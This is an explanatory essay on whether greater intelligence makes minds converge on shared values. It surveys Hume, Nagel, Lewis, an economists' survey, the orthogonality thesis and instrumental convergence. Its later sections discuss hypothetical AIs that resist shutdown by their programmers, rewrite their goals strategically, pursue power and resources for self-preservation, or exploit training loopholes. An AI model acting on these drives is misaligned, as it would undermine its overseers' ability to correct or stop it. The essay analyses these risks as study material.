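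A month later, Yudkowsky (1999) described objective morality as an unknown physical object that motivates superintelligences. The following month, he argued that even if morality is subjective, choices result from knowledge and so must change as intelligence grows. This claim is weaker because different minds' choices could change in different directions. All these messages concern morality and goals in general, rather than attachments to particular people or things.

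Yudkowsky later rejected his early view that superintelligence would bring "supermorality". In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that this had seemed obvious to him because he had used his own intelligence to construct his ethics. But his experience shows only that intelligence helps someone work out an ethical code, and a mind with other aims could use the same intelligence to pursue them. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he says he had imagined "should" as a kind of pure compulsion that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do. He had also assumed, without noticing, that this compulsion was what people mean by "right".

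### How emotions depend on beliefs

Psychologists have good reasons to think that emotions depend on beliefs. According to appraisal theories, which Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered in the 1960s, emotions arise from people's judgements about what events mean for them. People feel fear when they judge that they are in danger, anger when they judge that someone has wronged them, and sadness when they judge that they have lost something for good. If the judgement changes, the emotion often changes with it. For example, you might be furious with a stranger who shoves you on the pavement until you realise they were pushing you out of the way of a bicycle.

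Because emotions depend on beliefs, people can also criticise them as mistaken. Philosophers say that fear fits something dangerous but not something harmless. In *Feeling Rational*, written after his change of mind, Yudkowsky calls an emotion irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs or on bad ways of forming them. Someone who dreams that their dead brother is alive is happy because of a false belief, and becomes sad when they wake and remember the truth. He adds that facing the facts can strengthen feelings as well as weaken them, because people sometimes escape a strong emotion by denying the facts that would cause it.

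In Lazarus's account, every emotion also depends partly on goals. People judge what happened, whether it matters to their goals, and whether it helps or hinders those goals. Two fans of opposing football teams who hear the same final score believe the same thing about the match, but one is delighted and the other miserable. Both emotions fit the facts, given the team each fan supports, and no further information about the match would make the fans feel the same.

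Emotions can also change while beliefs stay the same. Grief usually eases over the years, although the mourner still knows that the person is dead. An appraisal theorist could reply that the loss comes to matter less to the mourner's life, but that is a change in the mourner's needs and plans. In other cases the belief changes and the emotion stays, as when someone learns that flying is safe but is still terrified of it. A more capable mind might be better at bringing its fears into line with its beliefs, but it would have to want to.

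### Goals that wait for facts

The case for convergence is stronger when a goal refers to something that people have yet to discover. Grace and Hugh both want whatever is good for their daughter, but Grace has set her heart on a small village school and Hugh on a large one in town, because they disagree about where she would be happier. As they learn how she copes with crowds, they should come to want the same school, without either of them changing their final values.

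People have many goals without knowing exactly what they involve, such as being healthy, being a good friend or doing the right thing. The more goals of this kind a mind has, the more its particular desires will change as it learns. People may be tempted to think that attachments follow from facts because they often see a desire change after an argument but don't see the steady goal behind it.

Such goals lead minds to agree only if two conditions hold. The minds must be asking about the same thing, as Grace and Hugh are because they share a daughter, and their question must have an answer. Suppose Grace thinks a good life is a pleasant one, while Hugh thinks it is one in which their daughter gets what she wants. They could agree about every effect of each school and still disagree about which is better for her. A moral realist could say that at least one of them is wrong about what is good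 for her, and that a capable enough mind would find out who. If there is no fact about what is good for her, Grace and Hugh are using the same words for different goals.

### Hume and Smith on motivation

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that beliefs alone can never move anyone. He held that a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, such as a burglar downstairs, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. In a passage quoted in *Reason vs the Passions*, a blog post on the *Treatise*, he says he might want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but if you convince him he is mistaken, "my longing ceases".

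Hume accepted that learning a fact can end a desire, but he thought this happens only with the help of other desires. Learning that a fruit tastes bad, for example, makes no difference to someone who doesn't care how food tastes. He also argued that reason can't show a passion to be false. In his view, reason discovers truth and falsehood, which depend on whether something agrees with how things are. A passion can't agree or disagree with how things are, he thought, because it doesn't represent anything. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

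Hume's argument about truth is open to question, because fear of a dog seems to represent the dog as dangerous, and the dog may be harmless. He could answer that only the belief accompanying the fear is false. Even if fear itself can be false, learning that a dog bites will frighten only people who already care about something the dog threatens, such as their own safety or someone else's.

In 1987, Michael Smith offered a modern version of Hume's view based on direction of fit. He argued that a person who acts for a reason must have a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and any such state is a desire. He concluded that nobody acts for a reason without a desire, although they also need beliefs about how to satisfy it. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* uses the name "Humean theory of motivation" for the claim that motivation always requires desire.

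Smith's argument leaves open that beliefs might produce desires. Smith himself thinks that believing you have good reason to do something should make you want to do it, and will, at least if you are rational. That probably explains why Joshua May lists Smith's 1994 book, *The Moral Problem*, among the works that oppose Humeanism, even though Smith is one of the best-known defenders of the claim that all action involves desire.

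### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising a reason can create a desire. Someone who has just eaten may go out to buy food because they know they will be hungry tomorrow. On Nagel's account, this belief about tomorrow explains their desire to buy food, and they need no separate desire to look after their future self. He thought altruism works in a similar way, because someone who fully accepts that other people are as real as themselves can see other people's needs as reasons to act.

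A Humean would reply that nearly everyone cares about their own future, and that we notice this concern only when it is missing. Parfit's man, who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays, lacks it. Nagel would call him irrational, and may be right, but getting better at prediction and planning would not make him care about that pain.

John McDowell argued in the late 1970s that a kind person sees situations differently from an unkind one. Suppose a shy guest is uncomfortable at a party. On McDowell's view, someone who sees this as a kind person does will be moved to help without needing any further desire, and anyone who remains unmoved has not seen quite the same thing. Some philosophers use the word "besire" for a mental state that both represents the world and motivates action.

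Humeans say that the kind and the unkind guest perceive the same fact, but only the kind one wants to help. Depression seems to support this view, because a depressed person can still believe they ought to ring a friend yet lose all inclination to do it. McDowell could answer that depression changes how the person sees the friend's situation. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle this disagreement.

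Whether McDowell is right makes little difference to whether capable minds converge. A confidence trickster may predict a shy person's feelings better than a kind person can. If McDowell is right, the trickster lacks a certain kind of understanding, but getting better at prediction wouldn't necessarily provide it.

People's motives do tend to follow their moral beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation treats as the basic phenomenon to explain. If a woman becomes convinced that her plan is wrong and an alternative is right, she ordinarily becomes motivated to choose the alternative. Her new belief may have motivated her by itself, or she may have wanted all along to do whatever is right, just as Grace and Hugh want whatever is good for their daughter. Smith rejected the second explanation because it makes good people seem to care more about doing right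 than about the people they help. But it may be true of some people, and if so, minds without the desire to do whatever is right could accept the same moral arguments and act as they did before.

### Lewis's "desire as belief" result

The philosopher David Lewis used decision theory in 1988 to attack the idea that desires follow beliefs about what is good. *Desire Expectation Invariance* explains that his target was the claim that nobody can believe something would be good without wanting it. On that claim, anyone who believes it would be good to help an old lady across the street must want to help her. Lewis turned this into an equation, in which a rational person's desire for A is exactly as strong as their belief that A would be good:

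V(A) = P(A is good)

Here V(A) is the strength of the desire on a scale from 0 to 1, and things are either good or not, with nothing in between.

Suppose Iris's sister has applied for a job abroad. Let A be the claim that her sister got the job. Iris assigns a probability of 1/2 to A and 1/2 to the claim that getting the job would be good, and she treats the two claims as independent. A friend who knows whether each claim is true then tells her only that at least one of them is. Later, Iris learns that her sister got the job.

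| | At first | After the friend's remark | After learning that her sister got the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Did not get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Did not get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability that getting the job is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
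| **The same probability, supposing that she got it** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to Lewis's equation, Iris's desire for her sister to have got the job should rise to 2/3 after the remark and fall back to 1/2 after the news. Her beliefs change sensibly, because the friend's remark gave her some reason to think the job would be good, and the news then showed that the remark would have been true either way.

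Her desire should not fall, however, according to the decision theory that Lewis used, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. To work out how desirable A is, one supposes that A is true and averages the value of the different ways things might then be:

V(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A)

where each w is a complete way things might be. Learning A leaves this sum unchanged, because the calculation already supposes that A is true. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance. If Lewis's equation holds both before and after Iris learns A, then:

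1. Her probability that A is good, after learning A, equals her desire for A after learning it.
2. By Invariance, that desire equals her desire before learning A.
3. Her earlier desire equals her earlier probability that A is good.

So the equation requires

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

After the friend's remark, the left side of Lewis's equation is 1/2 and the right side is 2/3. Iris has reasoned correctly, so her desires can't always match her beliefs in the way the equation requires.

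One reply is that nobody needed that equation. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that a rational person desires something to the degree that they expect it to be good, and that this is consistent with decision theory. If Iris calculates the job's expected goodness, supposing that her sister got it, she gets 1/2 at every stage, as in the last row of the table. Broome thought Humeans and their opponents should both accept this principle, so it doesn't tell us whether beliefs about goodness produce desires or reflect desires people already have.

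In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe what they call the indexicality loophole. The word "here" refers to different places depending on where it is said. Similarly, if what counts as good depends partly on Iris's state of mind, "getting the job is good" may make a slightly different claim once her beliefs have changed. The probabilities 2/3 and 1/2 would then belong to different claims and need not be equal. Hájek and Pettit argue that several theories of ethics are committed to goodness of this kind. This preserves the link between beliefs and desires but gives little reason to expect convergence, because two minds in different states could both be right about what is good and still want different things.

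Others have rejected Invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis assumed. In that formulation, a claim's desirability measures how welcome it would be as news, so anything a person is already certain of scores zero. Once Iris knows that her sister got the job, the claim is no longer news to her, so its desirability must change to zero. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* also argues against Invariance. But rejecting Invariance does not save every version of the thesis Lewis attacked, because Stefánsson and Bradley refute some versions without assuming it.

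Lewis therefore ruled out one exact formula, but not the broader idea that rational desires follow beliefs about goodness. Even if that idea is true, capable minds would converge only if they also agreed about what is good. They have a reason to agree only if there are facts about goodness that they can discover.

### Economists' estimates and values

Economists have tested a practical version of the argument by asking whether people who want different policies mainly disagree about the facts. In 1953, Milton Friedman wrote that disinterested citizens who disagreed about economic policy mostly did so because they predicted different consequences, and that progress in economics could in principle remove such disagreements. For example, he thought that supporters and opponents of minimum wage laws both wanted people to earn a living wage, but disagreed about whether the laws would help them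 do so.

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. Fuchs had already surveyed 50 leading health economists, who agreed fairly well about what determines health and health spending but much less about health policy. On the index from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, they averaged 0.52 on the factual questions and 0.77 on policy. Their few factual disagreements did not seem to explain their disagreements about policy.

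For the new study, the three economists sent questionnaires in the summer of 1996 to specialists at 40 leading American universities. Sixty-five labour economists (a 39% response rate) and 69 specialists in taxation and public spending (66%) replied. They rated how strongly they favoured or opposed several policies on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how much a 10% rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment. They also answered four questions about their values, including how much they favoured redistributing income and how they weighed efficiency against equality.

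The specialists disagreed widely about policies in their own fields. At least three-quarters of them took the same side on only one of 13 proposals, a 25-cent rise in the gasoline tax. On a typical proposal, their answers varied about as much as if they had been spread evenly along the whole scale.

Their values predicted their policy views better than their factual estimates did. Among labour economists, the median correlation with policy views was 0.53 for answers about values and 0.18 for factual estimates. In the other group, the figures were 0.35 and 0.13. The correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.19 and 0.15, for the factual estimates that economic theory connects to the policy in question. The next table shows what share of the variation in policy views each kind of answer accounts for.

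| Proposal | Factual estimates alone | Values alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Raise the gasoline tax | 0.5% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| End affirmative action | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Fund schools at state level | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |
| Require individual savings accounts for retirement | 8.8% | 2.2% | 10.1% |

Fuchs and colleagues found little support for Friedman's claim in his own example, the minimum wage. Labour economists' estimates of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy predicted almost nothing about whether they supported it. The results on schools fit his claim better, since people who expected state funding to raise test scores were more likely to favour it. Economists who blamed employers' discrimination for more of the pay gap between men and women were also less willing to end affirmative action, even after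 allowing for their values. Averaged over all the proposals in each survey, values alone account for about 34% of the variation in support among labour economists and 20% in the other group surveyed, compared with 9% and 11% for factual estimates alone.

These numbers probably understate the influence of facts. The questionnaire may have left out the estimates that mattered most to respondents. For instance, someone could support a higher minimum wage because of who they think would get the extra money, whatever they believe about job losses. Economists also interpreted some questions differently, which makes any real link look weaker. In another survey, labour economists who expected larger job losses were less supportive of raising the minimum wage, though that study did not control for differences in values.

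The survey also cannot fully separate values from beliefs. An economist might put efficiency before equality because they think redistribution does great damage to the economy. Fuchs and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, but found it hard to devise a test. Values and factual estimates were also related more often than chance would explain, so either the economists' values had influenced their estimates or the reverse.

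The specialists were also far from agreeing on the facts. For each estimate, they gave a range that they were 95% sure contained the true figure. On a typical question, about 41% of the labour economists' ranges and 34% of the other group's didn't include the average estimate of their own colleagues. So we can't infer from the survey what they would want if they knew everything relevant. Economists later moved closer together on some policies, but later surveys don't show whether this was because of new evidence or changing values.

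Despite these doubts, the results count against the idea that agreement on the facts would end most policy disputes. Views about taxes and wages may also be easier to change with evidence than love for a person or country, because people usually support a policy for its effects.

### Attachments that facts can dissolve

Learning the facts weakens an attachment most when it depends on a false belief. A man who has fallen in love with a woman he met online may discover that three fraudsters wrote all her messages. He may miss her for a while, but the woman he loved doesn't exist. Someone who treasures a coin only because they think it helps them win bets has no reason to keep it once they check their results and find that it doesn't. Capable minds should lose attachments like these, which would make them more alike.

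The outcome is less clear when someone values a friend for qualities the friend turns out to lack. Suppose you learn that a friend whose honesty you admired has been lying to you for years. You might end the friendship, or you might stay because of everything else you have been through together. Your choice depends on how much honesty matters to you, which the discovery doesn't determine.

Some attachments outlast the beliefs they began with. Some parents who learn that a hospital gave them the wrong baby still choose to keep the child they have raised. Their love no longer depends on the mistaken belief that the child is biologically theirs. Other people could accept the same facts about the family without coming to love the child as they do.

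Learning where an attachment came from might still weaken it. A parent who accepts that hormones and years of habit produced their love for their child could start to feel that the love is a kind of trick. Another parent who also accepts this explanation might find it interesting and love their child just as much.

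## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

If beliefs alone do not settle what a mind cares about, an extremely intelligent mind could perhaps want almost anything. This idea is known as the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom states as "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

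### Possible and likely goals

The thesis allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal or the processing power to act on it. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Intelligence here means only instrumental skill, so a highly intelligent agent could still be irrational in some richer sense.

Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone by themselves would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Suppose Hume was wrong, and some moral beliefs do motivate everyone who holds them. The thesis could still be true for any of three reasons:

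1. The agent might have another desire that is strong enough to win. It could feel some pull towards kindness and want paperclips far more.
2. The agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs, because understanding moral truths might take an ability that prediction and planning do not.
3. Engineers might build a powerful system so unlike a human mind that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

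An opponent who hopes to refute the thesis by appealing to moral beliefs has to rule out all three.

The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that almost any pairing of high intelligence and motivation is possible from the claim that all such pairings are about equally likely. Bostrom suggests judging what is likely from what an AI's designers know how to build into it or, if the AI copies a human brain, from that brain.

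Claims about what is possible can also be stronger or weaker. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two of them by whether the agent's surroundings matter. Yudkowsky uses "strong" for a different claim, about how hard it is to give an agent a goal.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
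|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal in some environment | A wide range of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have anywhere |
| Strong (Miller and colleagues) | They can go together in every environment | An environment where intelligent agents give up certain goals |
| Strong (Yudkowsky) | Giving an intelligent agent a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal | Goals that are easy to pursue but hard to combine with high intelligence |
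| Equal likelihood | An intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another | Anything that favours some goals over others |

The last claim is almost certainly false, since companies choose what to train their AI systems to do. The weak version is much harder to refute, but it implies only that intelligence alone does not guarantee good values.

### Agents that change their own goals

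An intelligent agent usually has a good reason to keep its final goal, because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would usually reject a suggestion to care about ecosystems instead, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their child, even if they knew they would be content afterwards.

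But sometimes an agent can serve its goal by changing it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would not believe it, because once it was powerful it would gain by breaking the promise. So it openly rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Suppose it has a 5% chance of surviving with its old goal, in which case it will make 100 tonnes of paperclips, and a 90% chance of surviving with the new goals, in which case it will make 50 tonnes. It can expect to make 5 tonnes if it keeps its old goal and 45 if it changes, so an agent that cares only about paperclips will choose to care about its programmers' wishes too.

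This works if the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly see. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need anyone's trust, and Miller and colleagues accept the full orthogonality thesis in that case. Their example refutes only the strong version of the thesis, that every environment allows every pairing of intelligence and goals.

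A series of such changes can leave an agent with goals very different from its original ones. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and each rewrites itself to value both equally so that they can trust each other. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their current goals, the extra thumbtacks they would gain from peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The first AI accepted both changes willingly, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by committing from the start to refuse any later change that would lead to fewer paperclips, but its first ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

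### Where goals end up

We can picture an agent's changing goals as a path across a landscape. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, credits the mathematician Stuart Armstrong with this idea, and asks at how many places such paths can end:

- **Almost anywhere.** This is what the orthogonality thesis suggests. Most goals are stable once an agent has them.
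- **One place.** Every sufficiently intelligent agent ends up with the same goal, wherever it started.
- **A few places.** Goals are like rain that runs down into one of several valleys, and where an agent ends up depends on where it began.
- **Nowhere.** Goals go on changing forever.

The most familiar reason to expect intelligent agents to converge on the same goals is moral realism, the view that there are moral truths. For realism to lead to convergence, any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to discover those truths, and any agent that discovers them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but doesn't rule it out.

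Agents might also come to share goals through curiosity. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) observes that knowledge is useful for almost any goal, so superintelligent minds would all try to understand the universe. If they discovered that it had a purpose, they might all adopt that purpose in place of their earlier goals. Like the Moral Realism Tall Order, this would still require the discovery to change what they want.

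Even if all intelligent minds ended up with the same goals, those goals might not be good for humans. The purpose of the universe might have nothing to do with humans. Or the moral truth might be that we should create as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on that truth would have reason to turn all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

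Many people who worry about AI argue from two premises. The first is that we may well build superintelligent AI and would not be able to control it. The second, called the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They conclude that superintelligent AI might pursue a goal that leads to human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that escaped our control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense of the word but deny that the conclusion follows.

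Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear AI imagine it working out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't see what matters outside the game in the second case if it can in the first.

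Häggström replies that the program could consider whether some things are more important than winning, but that intelligence helps a mind reject false claims as well as accept true ones. If "more important" means more important to the program, the claim is false, because the program cares only about winning. If it means something like "does more to reduce suffering", the claim is true, and the program can accept it and go on playing. Accepting it would change the program's goal only if there were moral truths that nobody can grasp without being motivated by them.

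Müller and Cannon can point out that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Häggström suggests that people do this because they are confused about what they ultimately want, so they try one goal after another until something feels right. That may be correct, but it limits his reply to agents with one perfectly clear final goal, and humans, the only generally intelligent beings we know well, are not like that. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

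The objection barely weakens the orthogonality thesis, which was always about instrumental skill. It is a stronger objection to using the thesis to make predictions about real AI systems, because those systems may not have clear goals to protect.

### Working out an unclear goal

Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is unclear. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation count. If a paperclip has to be useful, there must be paper and people who want to clip it together, so an AI that killed everyone would fail at its task. Programmers cannot settle all such questions in advance, and a capable AI would have to work out the rest.

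It is hard to see how anyone could work out a final goal. If the AI has a standard for judging possible answers, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has none, its choice is arbitrary. Petersen thinks it could instead look for coherence, which means adjusting all its beliefs and aims until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. People do something similar when they know they want to be happy and try to decide what a happy life would be. He then argues as follows:

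1. An AI that seeks coherence must make its present plans fit with those of its future selves.
2. Software can copy itself, split and merge, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate successor.
3. There is equally no sharp line between the AI and its predecessors, who include the people who designed it, or between those people and everyone else.
4. So the AI must look for goals that fit with everybody's goals, and this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

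The argument is weakest at the third step. An AI has reason to help its successors because they will pursue its goal, whether or not we call them the same AI. But its designers may want something different. The AI could understand exactly what they intended and not care, just as people who know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children still use contraception.

Petersen recognises two other gaps. Someone might specify a simple goal so exactly that the AI has nothing left to work out. Coherence also may not be enough for ethics, because we can imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent minds would automatically be ethical at about 30%. This is an estimate of likelihood, so even a much higher figure would be compatible with the weak orthogonality thesis. The argument does give designers a reason to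 build AI systems that treat human intentions as evidence of what the systems' goals mean, but designers would have to build in this behaviour.

### Neither independent nor locked together

Goals and intelligence could also be more loosely related. According to the obliqueness thesis, becoming more intelligent changes what a mind wants but doesn't make all minds want the same things. The name comes from lines that meet at a slant instead of a right angle.

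One argument for it is that unintelligent minds often have inconsistent preferences. Suppose Rosa prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. She has an apple, and will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She then has an apple again, but has lost three pence. If she were more intelligent, she would probably notice this and change her preferences. Reversing any one of the three would solve the problem, but each reversal gives a different ranking of the fruits, so her intelligence doesn't determine which ranking she should adopt.

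A mind may also learn that the world does not contain what it thought it wanted. Someone who wants to survive, and thinks this means keeping the same atoms, will have to reconsider what they want when they learn that the body constantly replaces its atoms. They might decide to care about their memories, or about their living body, and two people could decide differently. Not every discovery forces this kind of change, since people who learn that sunsets result from the Earth turning can go on loving them.

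A more technical argument holds that nobody can cleanly separate an agent's values from its beliefs. In standard decision theory, an agent chooses the act *a* with the highest total of

P(w) × U(a, w)

added up over every way *w* the world might be, where P is probability and U is how much the agent values the result. Suppose Leo insures his bicycle. We could describe him as thinking theft unlikely and minding it a lot. But we could also double the probability of every world in which a thief comes and halve the value of every result in those worlds. Each product would stay the same, and so would every choice he makes. (Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 shrinks all the products equally, so it makes no difference.) If greater intelligence changes his beliefs, and we can't say for certain where his beliefs end and his values begin, we also can't say that it leaves his values alone.

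This last argument is weaker than the other two because, even if Leo's choices fit both descriptions, only one may be true of what goes on in his head. Together, the three arguments are a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's strong version of the orthogonality thesis, because some goals rest on confusions that an intelligent mind would find hard to maintain. They do not refute the weak version, and they give no reason to expect a single endpoint. They suggest that intelligence makes some places on Häggström's landscape unstable but leaves many others where a mind could settle.

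### Values as part of intelligence

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that in living things, intelligence and values evolved together and cannot be separated. An animal notices food and danger because they matter to its survival, and it ignores most other things. It does not first form a neutral picture of its surroundings and then decide what it likes. For this reason, Heylighen calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden".

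He thinks any real intelligence needs values of this kind, because no mind can examine every option. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess offers far more possibilities. An agent therefore needs a sense of what is relevant at every step, and he doubts that a single fixed goal could supply it.

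Chess also shows why this fails as an objection to the orthogonality thesis. Chess programs cope with the enormous number of possible games by learning which positions are promising, with the single fixed goal of winning. Programs that play losing chess, where each side tries to give away its pieces, favor different moves. An agent does need a sense of relevance, but that sense can serve whatever goal it has. Similarly, all animals need some values, but evolution doesn't give them all the same ones. A cuckoo leaves its eggs in other birds' nests, while an elephant may look after a calf for years.

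Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. They learn from human writing, which contains people's values along with their knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn it, and a model asked to design a paperclip factory will not propose people as raw material. Learning from human writing makes some goals much more likely than others in these models, but it doesn't guarantee them. Developers also train models by rewarding them for good results, and Heylighen himself describes how systems trained this way can learn to exploit loopholes instead of doing what their designers intended.

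### Different goals and the same means

Agents with different final goals may still do many of the same things. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Take one AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and another that wants to plant as many oak trees as possible. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that both would want:

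- to survive, because an AI that no longer exists can neither calculate nor plant
- to keep their final goals, because an AI that stopped caring about oaks would stop planting them
- to think better and invent better technology
- to acquire resources, such as energy, materials and computers

An agent with a modest goal could also want a lot of resources. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might use every spare resource to recount them, since it could always become slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

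These tendencies have exceptions. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more knowledge. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the pursuit of power as a "default tendency" of agents with most possible final goals, provided they reason well about how to achieve them. It notes that two critics of the idea, Gallow and Thorstad, mainly criticize the existing arguments for it and do not claim to have a full case against it.

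Heylighen argues against it directly. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, lightning, burrowing rodents and so on, and no computer could finish the list. This shows that an agent can't plan for everything. But people save money because they don't know what will go wrong, and an AI that couldn't foresee its obstacles would have the same reason to build up reserves.

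Agents with different goals can seem to share their values, just as the hedonist and the preference theorist both favour good health. The pi calculator and the oak planter might both keep their contracts, pay for a reliable electricity grid and oppose wars that could destroy them. But their goals would conflict if the pi calculator could get more computers by building over a forest.

Agents that want the same means can also become enemies. Each AI wants resources for itself, as Ana and Ben each want the school place for their own daughter. If there is only one power station, the two AIs will fight over it because their intermediate goals are alike.

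### From useful habits to final values

Something that an agent does only because it is useful may become something it values for its own sake. Suppose two traders meet repeatedly, and each can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest they get 3 each, and if both cheat they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After any cheating, neither trusts the other again. If the chance of another meeting is always w, then

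honesty is worth 3/(1 − w), and cheating now is worth 5 + w/(1 − w)

so honesty pays better when w is above one-half. A trader who cares only about profit will be honest while this holds, and will cheat as soon as they learn that a meeting is the last. A trader who values honesty for its own sake will not. Anyone who can tell the two apart will prefer to deal with the second, who may therefore end up richer, despite having passed up some chances to cheat.

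In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that many human values arose in this way. Groups whose members cooperate tend to defeat individuals who don't, so competition favours affection, which holds groups together, and anger, which leads people to punish cheats. Natural selection gave our ancestors these values without anyone intending it, but an AI that can rewrite itself could adopt such values on purpose, like the one that came to care about its programmers.

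Miller and colleagues think extreme competition could push this much further. Suppose many AIs need the same scarce resources, have the same technology, die if they fall even slightly behind, and can't agree to compete less fiercely. Any AI that still gives some weight to paperclips will lose to one that gives all that weight to being a good ally and a dangerous enemy. The survivors would then have almost identical final goals. Their values really would have converged, but because of competition, so their agreement would give them no reason to think those values correct.

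Such harsh conditions may never arise, and competition does not always make the competitors alike. Millidge points to plankton, which compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean yet have evolved into a huge variety of species. When one type becomes common, others do well by evolving to counter it.

The values that competition produces may also depend on limited intelligence. Millidge lists several conditions for cooperative values to evolve, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, a memory for who cheated, and limits on what anyone can calculate. A rule such as "do not steal" saves people from working out, each time, whether a theft would benefit them. A mind that could work this out easily might cooperate just as often without needing the rule.

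One comment on Millidge's talk compares habits with real friendship. Children learn to ask their parents for lifts, and drop the habit almost at once when it stops being useful. If an AI is friendly only out of habit, it may drop its friendliness just as quickly, and a more intelligent AI would notice sooner that friendliness was no longer useful. Friendship that an agent values for its own sake would survive, though it might not extend to everyone. Another comment suggests that competition made humans kind mainly to others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is much less encouraging.

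## Would idealised versions of people want the same things?

Getting better at prediction and planning may not change a mind's final goals. Philosophers have also considered a more demanding kind of improvement, imagining an idealised version of a person who has full information, reasons without error and has reflected for as long as needed. If everyone's idealised version wanted the same things, people's values would converge as they approached that ideal, even if greater intelligence alone left their values free to differ.

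### Why philosophers idealise

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes what people decide from what they would want if they knew the facts. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

Many philosophers hold that something is good for you because you would want it if you had full information and a clear head. On this account, you can want the wrong thing and correct your mistake, which would be impossible if things were good for you simply because you wanted them. The account needs no facts about value beyond facts about minds. It also explains why you should care about your own good, since the standard comes from you.

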